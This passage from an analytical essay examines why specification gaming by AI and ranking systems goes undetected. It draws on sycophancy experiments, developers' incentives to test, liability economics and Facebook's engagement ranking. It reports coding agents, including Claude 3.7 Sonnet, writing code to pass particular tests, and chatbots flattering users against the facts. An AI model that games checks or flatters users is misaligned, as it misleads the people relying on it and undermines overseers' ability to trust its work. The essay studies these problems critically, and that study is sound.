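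However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery, because Cheng and colleagues told the other version to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap must come from people softening, or taking offence, after a chatbot condemned them. The experiment does not show how either version compares with an even-handed adviser.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a better comparison, a neutral assistant that presented several perspectives without taking sides and had the same instructions on tone as the sycophantic one. In one of their studies, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, then chose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with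 the 33 percent expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who discussed personal matters with the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than those who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not measurably change. The harm to an average user over a few weeks therefore looks real but small. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other party in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did, so flattery alone may not explain the whole effect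 that Cheng and colleagues found.

### Whether users notice

Some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions and found people comparing different chatbots' answers and testing whether one chatbot stayed consistent. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites this study for the claim that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy. The study cannot establish that, because people who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, and their posts do not show how many others have not.

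Cheng and colleagues offer more direct evidence. Participants describing the assistant in their own words called the sycophantic version objective, fair or unbiased about as often as the critical one. Those who described the sycophantic version this way had mistaken its flattery for an outside opinion, which is what many people want when they ask for advice.

A single answer contains few clues that it is sycophantic. Jiang and colleagues asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80 percent of the time. They then asked again, adding only that the user preferred the opposite. The models reversed their verdict in between 5 and 56 percent of responses, and the more capable models did so less often. The researchers also trained programs to recognise a reversal from the text of the answer alone. Given one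 sycophantic answer and one that was not, the best program picked out the sycophantic one about 70 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers had forbidden the models to mention the user's preference, which removed the most obvious clues, so a real user might do somewhat better.

A user who suspects sycophancy can repeat the experiment by starting a new conversation and claiming the opposite view. If the chatbot agrees both times, its agreement is little evidence for either view. A rejected job applicant cannot test a hiring tool this way, so sycophancy is in this respect easier to expose than the tool's harms. Repeating the experiment works less well if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across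 14 models. Most people also test a friendly chatbot only after something has made them doubt it.

### Does more flattery win more approval?

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four assistants on more ordinary tasks, all using the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" assistant was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, the mildly sycophantic one to be supportive and criticise gently, and the strongly sycophantic one to agree even against the facts. The fourth had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer on a set of factual questions, the objective assistant finished with 81.9 percent correct, the one without special instructions with 59.6 percent and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7 percent.

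The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four assistants. Another 198 people used one to get comments on emails they had written. On a five-point scale, people in the discussions rated the objective assistant about 0.8 points lower than the unmodified one for respect and 0.6 points lower for satisfaction. But neither sycophantic assistant scored significantly higher than the unmodified one. Participants changed their opinions in about 37 percent of discussions, with no detectable difference between assistants. The final emails were equally good whichever assistant had commented on them.

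This narrows the claim that people reward flattery. People penalised the assistant that contradicted them, but their approval did not keep rising as the assistant became more sycophantic, perhaps because the unmodified model already agreed with users so often. On one set of opinion questions with two possible answers, it took the user's side 71.7 percent of the time. Training on such ratings might add little sycophancy to a model like this one, but a developer who tried to remove its existing sycophancy would see the model's ratings fall.

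The results on harm are less informative. Each assistant had only about 50 users in each study, so the studies could have missed moderate effects on opinion. The policy questions had no right answer for the assistant to distort, and bad advice on an email about noisy neighbours could do little harm. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed both the assistant's tone and how much it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which kept the instructions on tone constant, suggests that tone does not fully explain the dislike, at least when people talk about their own lives.

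Approval still did not reflect accuracy. Participants rated an assistant that abandoned nine in ten correct answers under pressure as highly as the standard model. They had no chance to discover the problem, because they never asked the assistant the factual questions, and a company that watched only their ratings would not have discovered it either.

### When a preference for agreement counts as harm

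Some people want agreement and know they are getting it. Noshin and colleagues found that users who face trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek affirmation for emotional support, and they argue against removing sycophancy altogether. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, most people who chose the sycophantic assistant did not claim that it gave the best advice. If a lonely man picks an agreeable personality for his assistant because he wants company, the system is doing what he chose it for. A critic could call that specification gaming only by replacing the man's purpose with the critic's own.

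A thumbs-up is weak evidence of such a settled preference because it records a reaction to one answer, usually from someone who has not seen another. A fairer test would be to show the user an even-handed answer as well, tell her the first was selected to please her, and ask which she would rather have received. If she then prefers the even-handed one, her approval was a mistake, and she has lost something by her own standards. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study who believed they were getting an unbiased opinion might well change their minds. Ibrahim and colleagues ran part of this test when they let people try all three assistants. A majority still chose the sycophantic one, so ignorance of the alternatives cannot explain every such preference. But those people were not told how the assistants differed, and they chose before any advice could go wrong.

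Harm is harder to judge when the chatbot has helped create the preference. A woman who talks to a flattering assistant for months may come to find her friends tiresome and sincerely prefer the assistant. Friends, books and jobs also change what people want, so the change alone does not prove harm. It would count as harm if she became lonelier and minded the loneliness. The three-week trial found a small drop in satisfaction and no withdrawal from other people, but these results are too limited to settle the question for people who use such assistants for years.

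The user's preference matters much less when somebody else is harmed. If a chatbot convinces a man that he was right in a quarrel, his friend may never get an apology. She gave no approval, and she would have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to apologise, not actual apologies, so nobody knows how often chatbots prevent apologies in this way.

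## Who has a reason to look

Patients whom an algorithm passes over and users whom a chatbot flatters seldom report a problem, so somebody else usually has to look for gaming to find it. Looking costs money, and the people who pay may not like what it finds. The developer's decision whether to look matters most, because the developer knows the system best and can usually test it most cheaply.

### When testing pays

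Suppose a developer is about to release a product that may have a hidden flaw. Let *p* be the chance that the flaw exists, *c* the cost of testing for it and *k* the cost of repairing it. If the developer does nothing, outsiders find an existing flaw with probability *q*, and the developer then loses *L* in fines, compensation and lost business. A developer that doesn't test expects to lose *pqL*. One that tests pays *c*, plus *k* if it finds the flaw, so testing pays only if

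*p*(*qL* − *k*) > *c*.

Take *p* = 0.2, *L* = $100 million, *k* = $5 million and *c* = $1 million. If outsiders have an even chance of finding the flaw (*q* = 0.5), testing saves 0.2 × (50 − 5) = $9 million before subtracting the cost of the test. If *q* is 0.02, an undiscovered flaw costs the developer $2 million on average, which is less than the repair, so testing would not save money even if it were free. Testing breaks even when *q* is 0.1. If *q* is between 0.05 and 0.1, the developer would repair a flaw it already knew about but would not pay to look for one.

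This assumes the test always finds the flaw. With a test that succeeds 58 percent of the time, like the best tool in AuditBench, the developer breaks even when *q* is about 14 percent. With a 15 percent success rate, *q* has to reach 38 percent. Poor tools therefore let flaws through and also give developers less reason to test.

Harm to other people affects the developer's decision only through *L*. Suppose the flaw would cost other people $40 million in total. Testing and repair would then prevent an average of $8 million of harm at an average cost of $2 million, but a developer facing a *q* of 0.02 would still have no financial reason to test for the flaw and repair it.

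So far, *L* has been the same whether or not the developer knew about the flaw. In practice, a court may be harsher on a company that found a flaw and didn't repair it. Suppose this raises *L* to $300 million. When *q* is 0.02, leaving a known flaw unrepaired costs the developer $6 million on average, so it will pay $5 million for the repair. But a developer that never looked expects to lose only $2 million from the same flaw. The harsher penalty therefore leads developers to repair flaws they find, but gives them another reason not to look.

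### Chosen ignorance

Economists and lawyers described this problem long before it arose in machine learning. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) showed that strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, gives the company the right incentive to investigate. This result depends on the company having to pay. In the example above, if outsiders find only 2 percent of flaws, testing is worth its cost to the company only when *L* exceeds $500 million.

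Many companies could not pay that much. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) models a company that cannot lose more than it has, pays only if damage occurs, and knows more than the regulator about its product's risk. In the model, companies that think their product is riskier investigate more, but still less than would be best for society.

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argued that the law can reward a manufacturer for staying ignorant. A person who falls ill has to prove that the product caused the illness, so the manufacturer, which could most easily do the research, benefits if nobody does it. Wagner (2004) extended the criticism to laws that do not require companies to assess the harm they may cause, but regulate them more if they do. She added that companies also spend money to discredit public research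 when the stakes are high. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposed liability rules that would make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

AI companies can have the same incentive. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that if a legal claim requires proof of recklessness, a model's maker might avoid liability by not investigating what the model says or why. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes treating a company's failure to run even minimal checks as evidence of recklessness. Examples include checking whether a system's stated probabilities match actual outcomes and whether it works on data unlike its training data. This rule would catch some careless companies, but the hospital algorithm could have passed such checks because it predicted costs accurately.

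Companies may keep what they learn to themselves. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened its users. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report that Microsoft patched the product but never published an account of the technical and institutional choices behind its behaviour. They attribute this to public relations, since a report would have helped other researchers but not Microsoft. OpenAI did publish a post-mortem on a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, but only after users had exposed the fault.

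Insurance can add to the problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that forensic findings about insured cyberattacks often go undisclosed because they could serve as evidence of negligence. They recommend that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Applying this evidence to AI is an extrapolation, and the lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, but insured companies would have much the same incentive to withhold findings about AI failures.

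Nobody knows how often AI developers choose ignorance, because a company that never ran a test may have no record of deciding against it. The formula also leaves out professional pride, employees' consciences and the wish to make a good product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Most such efforts remain voluntary, so a company can drop them when they become expensive.

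### Deployers and competitors

A deployer often has evidence that the developer lacks. An employer knows whom it hired and how they performed, and a hospital has its patients' medical records. But the deployer bought the system to save work, and testing it adds work. If the test reveals a problem, the deployer may have to compensate people, replace the system and justify having used it. The deployer can avoid all this by relying on the vendor's assurances.

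Public bodies have somewhat different incentives. The Dutch student-grant agency, for example, willingly gave auditors its data, but it already faced concerns about fairness, so *q* in the formula was no longer small.

In theory, buyers could make developers test. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that if buyers knew how much harm to expect from a product, and markets worked well, companies would invest the right amount in safety. The paper adds that buyers of AI systems probably won't know this, and that waiting for failures after release exposes buyers and the public to them. Even a fully informed buyer would have little reason to pay to protect a rejected applicant or a patient at another hospital.

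Competitors have a clearer motive, because they can win customers by exposing a rival's fault, and they have the skill to find it. But if the whole industry uses the same proxy, a company that attacks a rival's proxy invites questions about its own. The Society of Actuaries' comparison of ten health algorithms ranked them by how well they predicted costs, so a vendor that switched to predicting need could have ranked lower.

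Reputation can partly make up for what buyers don't know about safety, which gives companies a reason to take care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that this works less well as competition increases, whether from more companies or more similar products, so more competition does not reliably mean that more people look for faults. The evidence on liability is mixed, and in some studies more liability had little or no effect on product safety.

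### What buyers do when they cannot tell

In a market for lemons, buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Good products cost more to make, so their sellers leave if the price is too low. Average quality then falls, and so does the price.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the buyers' side of such a market with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could choose for themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. A good system was right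 90 percent of the time, and a bad one, or lemon, 15 percent.

Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score from earlier tests. One third of the lemons had a high score, because they did well in tests but poorly on new cases. A gamed system can look much the same to a buyer. Seeing the scores therefore helped less as lemons became more common, and made no significant difference when nine of the ten systems were lemons:

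| Lemons among the ten systems | Systems with a high score | How many of those were good | Average gain per task from seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 36 coins |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 24 coins |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | No significant gain |

Participants who saw no scores chose lemons about as often as chance would predict. They learned whether each answer was right, yet their estimates of how many systems were lemons barely improved. They overestimated the number when lemons were rare and underestimated it when lemons were common. Seeing the scores helped people choose better systems but did not change how much they delegated.

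In a final group, nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants also saw each system's data quality, which identified the good one with certainty. Even with this complete information, they delegated only 58 percent of their decisions to AI and lost about 147 coins on average by not delegating the rest.

The experiment had fixed prices and no real sellers, so it shows how buyers choose but not whether good developers would leave the market. Participants also learned after every decision whether it was right, whereas an employer using a hiring tool does not.

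### Journalists, academics and insurers

Journalists gain from exposing a fault, but they need a victim, a document or a demonstration that readers can follow. A rejection email sent at 1:30 a.m. makes a good story, but journalists can report an average difference of one chronic condition between patients with equal scores only after researchers have measured it.

Academics can do the measuring, and finding a serious fault can make a career, but they have less access to deployed systems than the companies do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes deployment issues, such as persuasion, medicine and finance.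 The companies increasingly focused on shaping and testing models before release.

Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to access. Companies hold the logs of how people use their products, and academics who work with a company often need its approval to publish. The classification relied on an AI model and keyword searches, so the percentages are approximate. The choice of topics also does not prove a motive, since researchers can study a model before release far more easily than its effects on people afterwards.

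Money may influence academics too. Casper and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a large majority of the computer science faculty examined had received funding from large technology companies or worked for them. These ties could affect which questions academics ask, though they do not make their findings wrong.

Insurers have a direct interest in *L* because they may have to pay it. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents falls under policies that were written for other purposes and whose premiums don't account for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If insurers begin to price the risk, they will have good reason to demand tests. But they would test for losses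 that lead to claims, and people don't file claims for losses they haven't noticed.

### Facebook's engagement ranking

Facebook did look at what its ranking system was doing. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions". Posts that started conversations would rank above those that people scrolled past. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site.

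Facebook's ranking used points to measure how meaningful an interaction was. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare for five, and a substantial comment for 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. But people also comment on and share posts because they are angry, and the score did not distinguish a family's congratulations from a quarrel among strangers.

Facebook's researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. European political parties told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative posts, because these now reached more people. Staff proposed that the system stop favouring posts predicted to be reshared through long chains of people, and Facebook did this for political and health content in 2020. According to an internal note, Zuckerberg would not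 extend this to other content if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure that was in doubt.

The repair was expensive because it would have reduced engagement, which the company's advertising revenue depends on. If the repair in the earlier example also cost $50 million in lost revenue, the developer would break even only if outsiders had a 60 percent chance of finding the flaw. A company that profits from a proxy can know about the gaming and still have little financial reason to stop it.

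The public learned of the research because Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied internal documents before leaving the company. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September 2021, more than three and a half years after the change. Facebook replied that the stories misrepresented its work and that the company was not the cause of political division.

The documents show what staff believed and what the company decided, but not how much harm the ranking did. Academics later worked with the company, now called Meta, on experiments around the 2020 American election. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order and others saw a feed without reshares. This considerably changed what they saw but did not measurably change their political attitudes. A short experiment on individual users could miss slower effects, or effects on what politicians and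 publishers choose to post.

Courts and regulators have mostly dealt with related matters:

- In 2023, 33 American states sued Meta in federal court over features that they say keep children hooked, and a judge let much of the case continue in 2024.
- In May 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings into whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children.
- In February 2025, an American appeals court rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. It relied mainly on Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post.
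- In April 2025, Kenya's High Court decided that it could hear claims that the ranking had spread incitement during the war in Ethiopia.

None of these steps resolved whether the 2018 objective was a bad proxy, and the Charleston attack happened before that objective existed. The EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission fine a very large platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, which could make *L* large enough to matter even to Meta.

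### Gaming that customers notice

Developers search hard for some kinds of specification gaming. A coding agent can make a program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem. The customer discovers this when the program fails on other inputs, and may switch to a rival's agent. Here *q* is high and the developer bears much of the loss.

Anthropic's conduct fits this account. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes wrote code to satisfy particular tests. Three months later, it announced that, by its own figures, the next models were 65 percent less likely to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks prone to them. Anthropic evidently thought customers would care. Its researchers have since looked inside a model during training for signs that it was reasoning about a grader. Outsiders also look for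 this kind of gaming, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is good evidence against the idea that developers generally prefer not to know. It also gives some hope for people other than customers, because training that discourages a model from rigging tests may make it less likely to game other objectives. But customers complain about faults that spoil their own work. If a coding agent builds a hiring tool that runs perfectly but penalises applicants for gaps in employment, the employer may be entirely satisfied.

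### Who is hurt, and for how long

These incentives suggest that gaming lasts longer when it hurts third parties than when it hurts paying customers. Third parties have less information and cannot punish the developer by buying elsewhere, so *q* and *L* tend to be lower.

The best available data come from *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in incidents. They used language models to sort the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, and the models' labels closely matched those of human coders on the samples checked.

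For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after. They counted an incident as missed if the company had not mentioned that type of risk before it happened and did not do so in its next filing either:

| Group of incidents | Share missed |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 33% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 98% |
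| Harm to individuals or organisations | 41% |
| Harm to groups | 53% |
| Harm to society | 78% |

The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents. Companies that only deployed a system had mentioned the type of risk beforehand in 24 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for companies that only provided one. When companies disclosed the risk of a system failure, they usually described it as a risk to themselves and did not mention the people it might hurt.

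Companies therefore acknowledge risks much more often when they stand to lose money. This is partly a result of the law, since the filings exist to inform investors. The size of the gap also depends on the categories used. When Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the incidents into seven broad types instead of 24, the share of social system harms missed fell from 98 to 58 percent, while the share of system failures missed stayed at 33 percent.

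Some harms to third parties have also entered the filings. Before 2024, companies missed 85 percent of incidents in which AI demeaned or stereotyped groups of people, but since then they have missed only 3 percent. Disclosure of many types of risk rose after the release of ChatGPT, and the researchers cannot separate this general rise from the effect of new laws. The disclosures are also often general, and a warning that AI may produce harmful content does not show that anyone has looked for it.

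None of this measures how long gaming lasts. Where the records gave both dates, an incident entered a database a median of 117 days after the harm began, and a quarter took more than 485 days. These figures combine all types of harm, and most of the incidents are not specification gaming. To test the prediction, someone would need to know when each case of gaming began, when it ended and who lost out. Even then, undiscovered cases would be missing, so recorded incidents probably understate how long hidden gaming lasts.

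## How the three obstacles work together

A case of specification gaming stays hidden only if the developer, outsiders and affected people all fail to discover it. If any one of them is likely to discover it, the obstacles facing the other two matter less. Far more gaming stays hidden when all three are likely to fail than when only one is.

### The combined chance of discovery

Let *d*, *o* and *a* be the chances that the developer, an outsider and an affected person discover a particular case. If these chances are independent, the chance that the case stays hidden is

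(1 − *d*)(1 − *o*)(1 − *a*).

The figures below are illustrative, not measured. In the first row, the developer has good reason to test the system, outsiders can examine it, and the people it affects usually notice its faults.

| Situation | Developer | Outsider | Affected person | Cases that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three routes work | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 6% |
| Only the developer is unlikely to find it | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 12% |
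| Only outsiders are unlikely to find it | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Only affected people are unlikely to find it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 20% |
| All three are unlikely to find it | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 71% |

Weakening one route alone adds 5 to 14 percentage points to the hidden share, but weakening all three adds 65 points, because each route had been catching much of what the others missed.

Repairing a single route can therefore greatly reduce the hidden share. If only affected people regain their 0.7 chance, the hidden share falls from 71 to about 22 percent. Restoring only the developer's chance leaves 35 percent hidden, and restoring only the outsiders' chance leaves 39 percent. Affected people make the most difference here because their chance had fallen furthest.

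The relative gap widens with time. If the same chances apply afresh each year, about 35 percent of cases in the worst situation are still hidden after three years, compared with about 1 in 4,600 in the best.

### Why the chances fall together

In practice the three chances are linked, because opacity lowers all of them. The developer's tests miss more, outsiders cannot tell what to test for, and affected people get no explanation that would connect their losses to the system.

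This makes averages misleading. Suppose half of all systems are like the first row of the table and half are like the last. The average chances of detection are then 0.4, 0.3 and 0.36, and multiplying the corresponding chances of a miss suggests that 27 percent of cases stay hidden. The true figure is 38 percent, because cases that one kind of observer misses tend to be missed by the others too.

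The observers also depend on one another. A developer has less reason to test when outsiders rarely find flaws, and journalists seldom investigate without a victim. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a similar chain between an AI vendor and the organisation that deploys its system. If switching to another vendor is expensive, the deployer can do little with evidence of harm, so it monitors less. Regulators then get less evidence, and the vendor has less reason to prevent harm, so it does no more than supply the documentation that buyers require.

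In the worked example, harm has a 60 percent chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing. With high switching costs, the vendor reduces this to 37 percent. Lower switching costs bring it down to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits brings it to zero. The parameters are invented, so only the direction of these changes means much.

Research on corporate fraud also suggests that discovery depends on many kinds of people. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, the media and industry regulators were important in exposing them, while investors, auditors and the financial regulator were less reliable than one might expect. People with access to information were more likely to come forward. When a learned system games its specification, even employees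 of the company that made it may not know, so they cannot report it.

Using AI to check AI can create another link. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, writes the chance of establishing that an AI system has failed as

θ₀(1 − *ξκ*),

where θ₀ is the chance with an independent checker, *ξ* is how far the checker and the system rely on the same underlying model, and *κ* is the share of errors that such systems have in common. If θ₀ is 0.5, the two share a model completely and 60 percent of errors are common, the chance falls to 0.2. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and this is a modelling assumption rather than a measurement, but a checker is clearly less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks.

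### Why larger fines are not enough

A larger fine could in principle make up for a low chance of discovery. The standard analysis goes back to the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, who argued that the expected penalty for an offence should equal the harm it does. If an offender pays only with probability *p*, the fine for harm *h* therefore has to be

*f* = *h* / *p*,

since the average payment, *p* × *h*/*p*, is then *h*. As Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, illustrates, a one-in-four chance of punishment calls for a penalty of four times the harm.

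If every discovery led to a fine, the expected fine would equal the harm only if the fine were about 1.06 times the harm (1/0.94) when all three routes work, or about 3.4 times (1/0.294) when all three are weak. For $40 million of harm, the fine would be about $43 million or $136 million, and a large company could pay either amount.

But a developer that discovers its own system's gaming may tell nobody. If only discoveries by outsiders and affected people lead to fines, the chance of a fine in the worst case is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or about 12 percent, and the fine has to be 8.5 times the harm. If only a quarter of those discoveries can be proved in court, the fine has to be 34 times the harm, or about $1.4 billion.

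Polinsky and Shavell note in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) that deterrence falls short when the right fine is more than the offender owns. Legislators also cap fines without regard to the chance of discovery. *AI Model Registries* (2024) cites European data protection law, which limits the most serious fines to 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The same paper puts Volkswagen's $4.3 billion penalty at about 1.9 percent of a year's sales revenue.

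Very large fines can also reduce the chance of punishment. Becker's model implies that a government can save money by catching very few offenders and fining them enormously, if offenders care only about the average penalty. But he points out that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high.

Wrongful accusations also become more serious. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses a firm that punishes people who game its scoring system. To deter them, the chance of detection multiplied by the punishment has to equal what they gain by gaming. Detection is costly, so the firm prefers the harshest punishment allowed and the least detection possible. But when the model includes the harm to people the firm wrongly accuses, and assumes that this harm grows faster than the punishment, the best punishment no longer depends on the gain from gaming. If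 that gain doubles, the chance of detection should double and the punishment should stay the same, provided the best punishment is below the legal maximum. Wrongful accusations are also a concern when regulators accuse companies of gaming, because a company with an opaque system may struggle to prove its innocence.

A regulator also has to know *p* to set the fine, and undiscovered cases make *p* hard to estimate. Even a good estimate of the average is not enough, because Craswell shows that when the law uses one average multiplier for all defendants, the best penalty is generally no higher than the simple formula gives, and may be lower. According to Hylton and Miceli's *Should Tort Damages Be Multiplied?* (2002), the multiplier in private lawsuits must also account for how many people it will encourage to sue. Larger damages will not lead people to sue over a loss they have not noticed.

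Better detection avoids many of these difficulties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an organisation that can comply with a data protection rule for 100 million rupees a year, or ignore it and risk losing 3.5 billion rupees in fines and reputational damage. Complying is cheaper if the yearly chance of being caught is above 2.9 percent. If underfunding the regulator lowers that chance to 2 percent, ignoring the rule is cheaper even with the maximum fine.

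### Human decision-makers are opaque too

Replacing an algorithm with a person would not necessarily make decisions easier to examine. A recruiter who turns down a woman may lie about the reason or not know it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that algorithms can therefore make discrimination easier to prove. It distinguishes the "screener", which scores the candidates, from the "trainer", the program that produces the screener from data. An investigator can ask which outcome the trainer had to predict and what data it used. The investigator can also change one detail of an application and rerun the screener to see whether the score changes, which is impossible with a recruiter's decision.

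The hospital case supports this, because researchers with access to the data could trace the disparity to the choice of the algorithm's target. But Kleinberg and colleagues start from a gap that someone has already observed, such as a difference between men's and women's hiring rates, and ask what caused it, so their method helps much less when nobody has noticed a gap.

It also depends on companies keeping the training data and the other components, and letting investigators experiment with them. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, detecting discrimination could become even harder. If the safeguards raised the outsiders' chance in the worst case from 0.1 to 0.5, the hidden share would fall from 71 to 39 percent, which is a large improvement but leaves a lot undiscovered.

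Opacity also means that investigators need more resources to find out how an algorithm decides, according to *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025). They can avoid tracing every variable by comparing the algorithm with a competing one, the paper notes, but the comparison still costs money.

Algorithms and people also differ in how their faults spread. If one recruiter treats an applicant unfairly, she may do better with the next, but ten employers using the same tool may all reject her for the same bad reason. However, the vendor can fix the tool once for all ten, which is much easier than retraining ten recruiters.

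### Testing a claim about hidden harm

A claim about hidden harm is worth taking seriously only if it predicts something that a thorough search might fail to find. Without such a prediction, the claim can seem impossible to disprove, because finding gaming confirms it, and if investigators find none, its supporters can reply that the gaming is well hidden.

Random audits provide such a test. Suppose a regulator picks 200 systems at random from a list of 10,000, examines each with full access, and finds serious gaming in 12, with 3 of those cases already public. It could then estimate that about 600 of the 10,000 systems have serious gaming, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 350 to 1,000, and that about three quarters of those cases were undiscovered. If the audits instead found no gaming, the regulator could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 150 of the systems had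 gaming of a kind the audits could detect. Anyone who had predicted widespread hidden gaming would then have to explain why thorough audits missed it.

A clean result is little evidence of safety if the audits are weak or the harm is very rare. But Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that when a harm occurs often enough, a clean result on a modest test is strong evidence of safety, stronger than a single reproduced failure is as evidence of danger.

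Investigators can also estimate what they have missed by comparing independent searches, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose one team finds 40 cases of gaming, another finds 30 in the same systems, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the cases, there are

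40 × 30 / 12 = 100

cases in total. The teams have found 58 different ones between them, so about 42 remain.

This works only if finding a case in one search does not make it more likely to turn up in the other. Teams that use the same tools tend to find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones, which makes the estimated total too low. If the overlap were 20 instead of 12, the estimated total would be 60, and with 50 different cases found, only 10 would seem to remain.

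A sudden burst of scrutiny can serve the same purpose. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the fraud at its client Enron came to light in 2001. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen. They needed new auditors, and journalists and investors looked for the next scandal among them. The economists compared how often frauds that had begun before the scrutiny came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

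The economists assumed that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, and checked this against earlier research and their own data. If that is right, the difference between the two groups must reflect the extra scrutiny. They estimated from the ratio that only about a third of frauds come to light in normal times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. This is an upper limit, because even the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds. Most of the cases were allegations that the companies settled out of court.

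If a major AI vendor collapsed and its customers had to have their systems examined again, researchers could do a similar study. The fraud result does not apply directly to specification gaming, since people inside a company usually know about a fraud, but it shows that researchers can estimate how much normal scrutiny misses.

### When an imperfect proxy is still an improvement

A system that games its specification may still do better than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on pretrial detention decisions by New York judges. An algorithm that identified the riskiest defendants more accurately than the judges did could in principle allow the city to jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would benefit most. Rejecting such a system because its measure of risk was imperfect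 could do more harm than using it.

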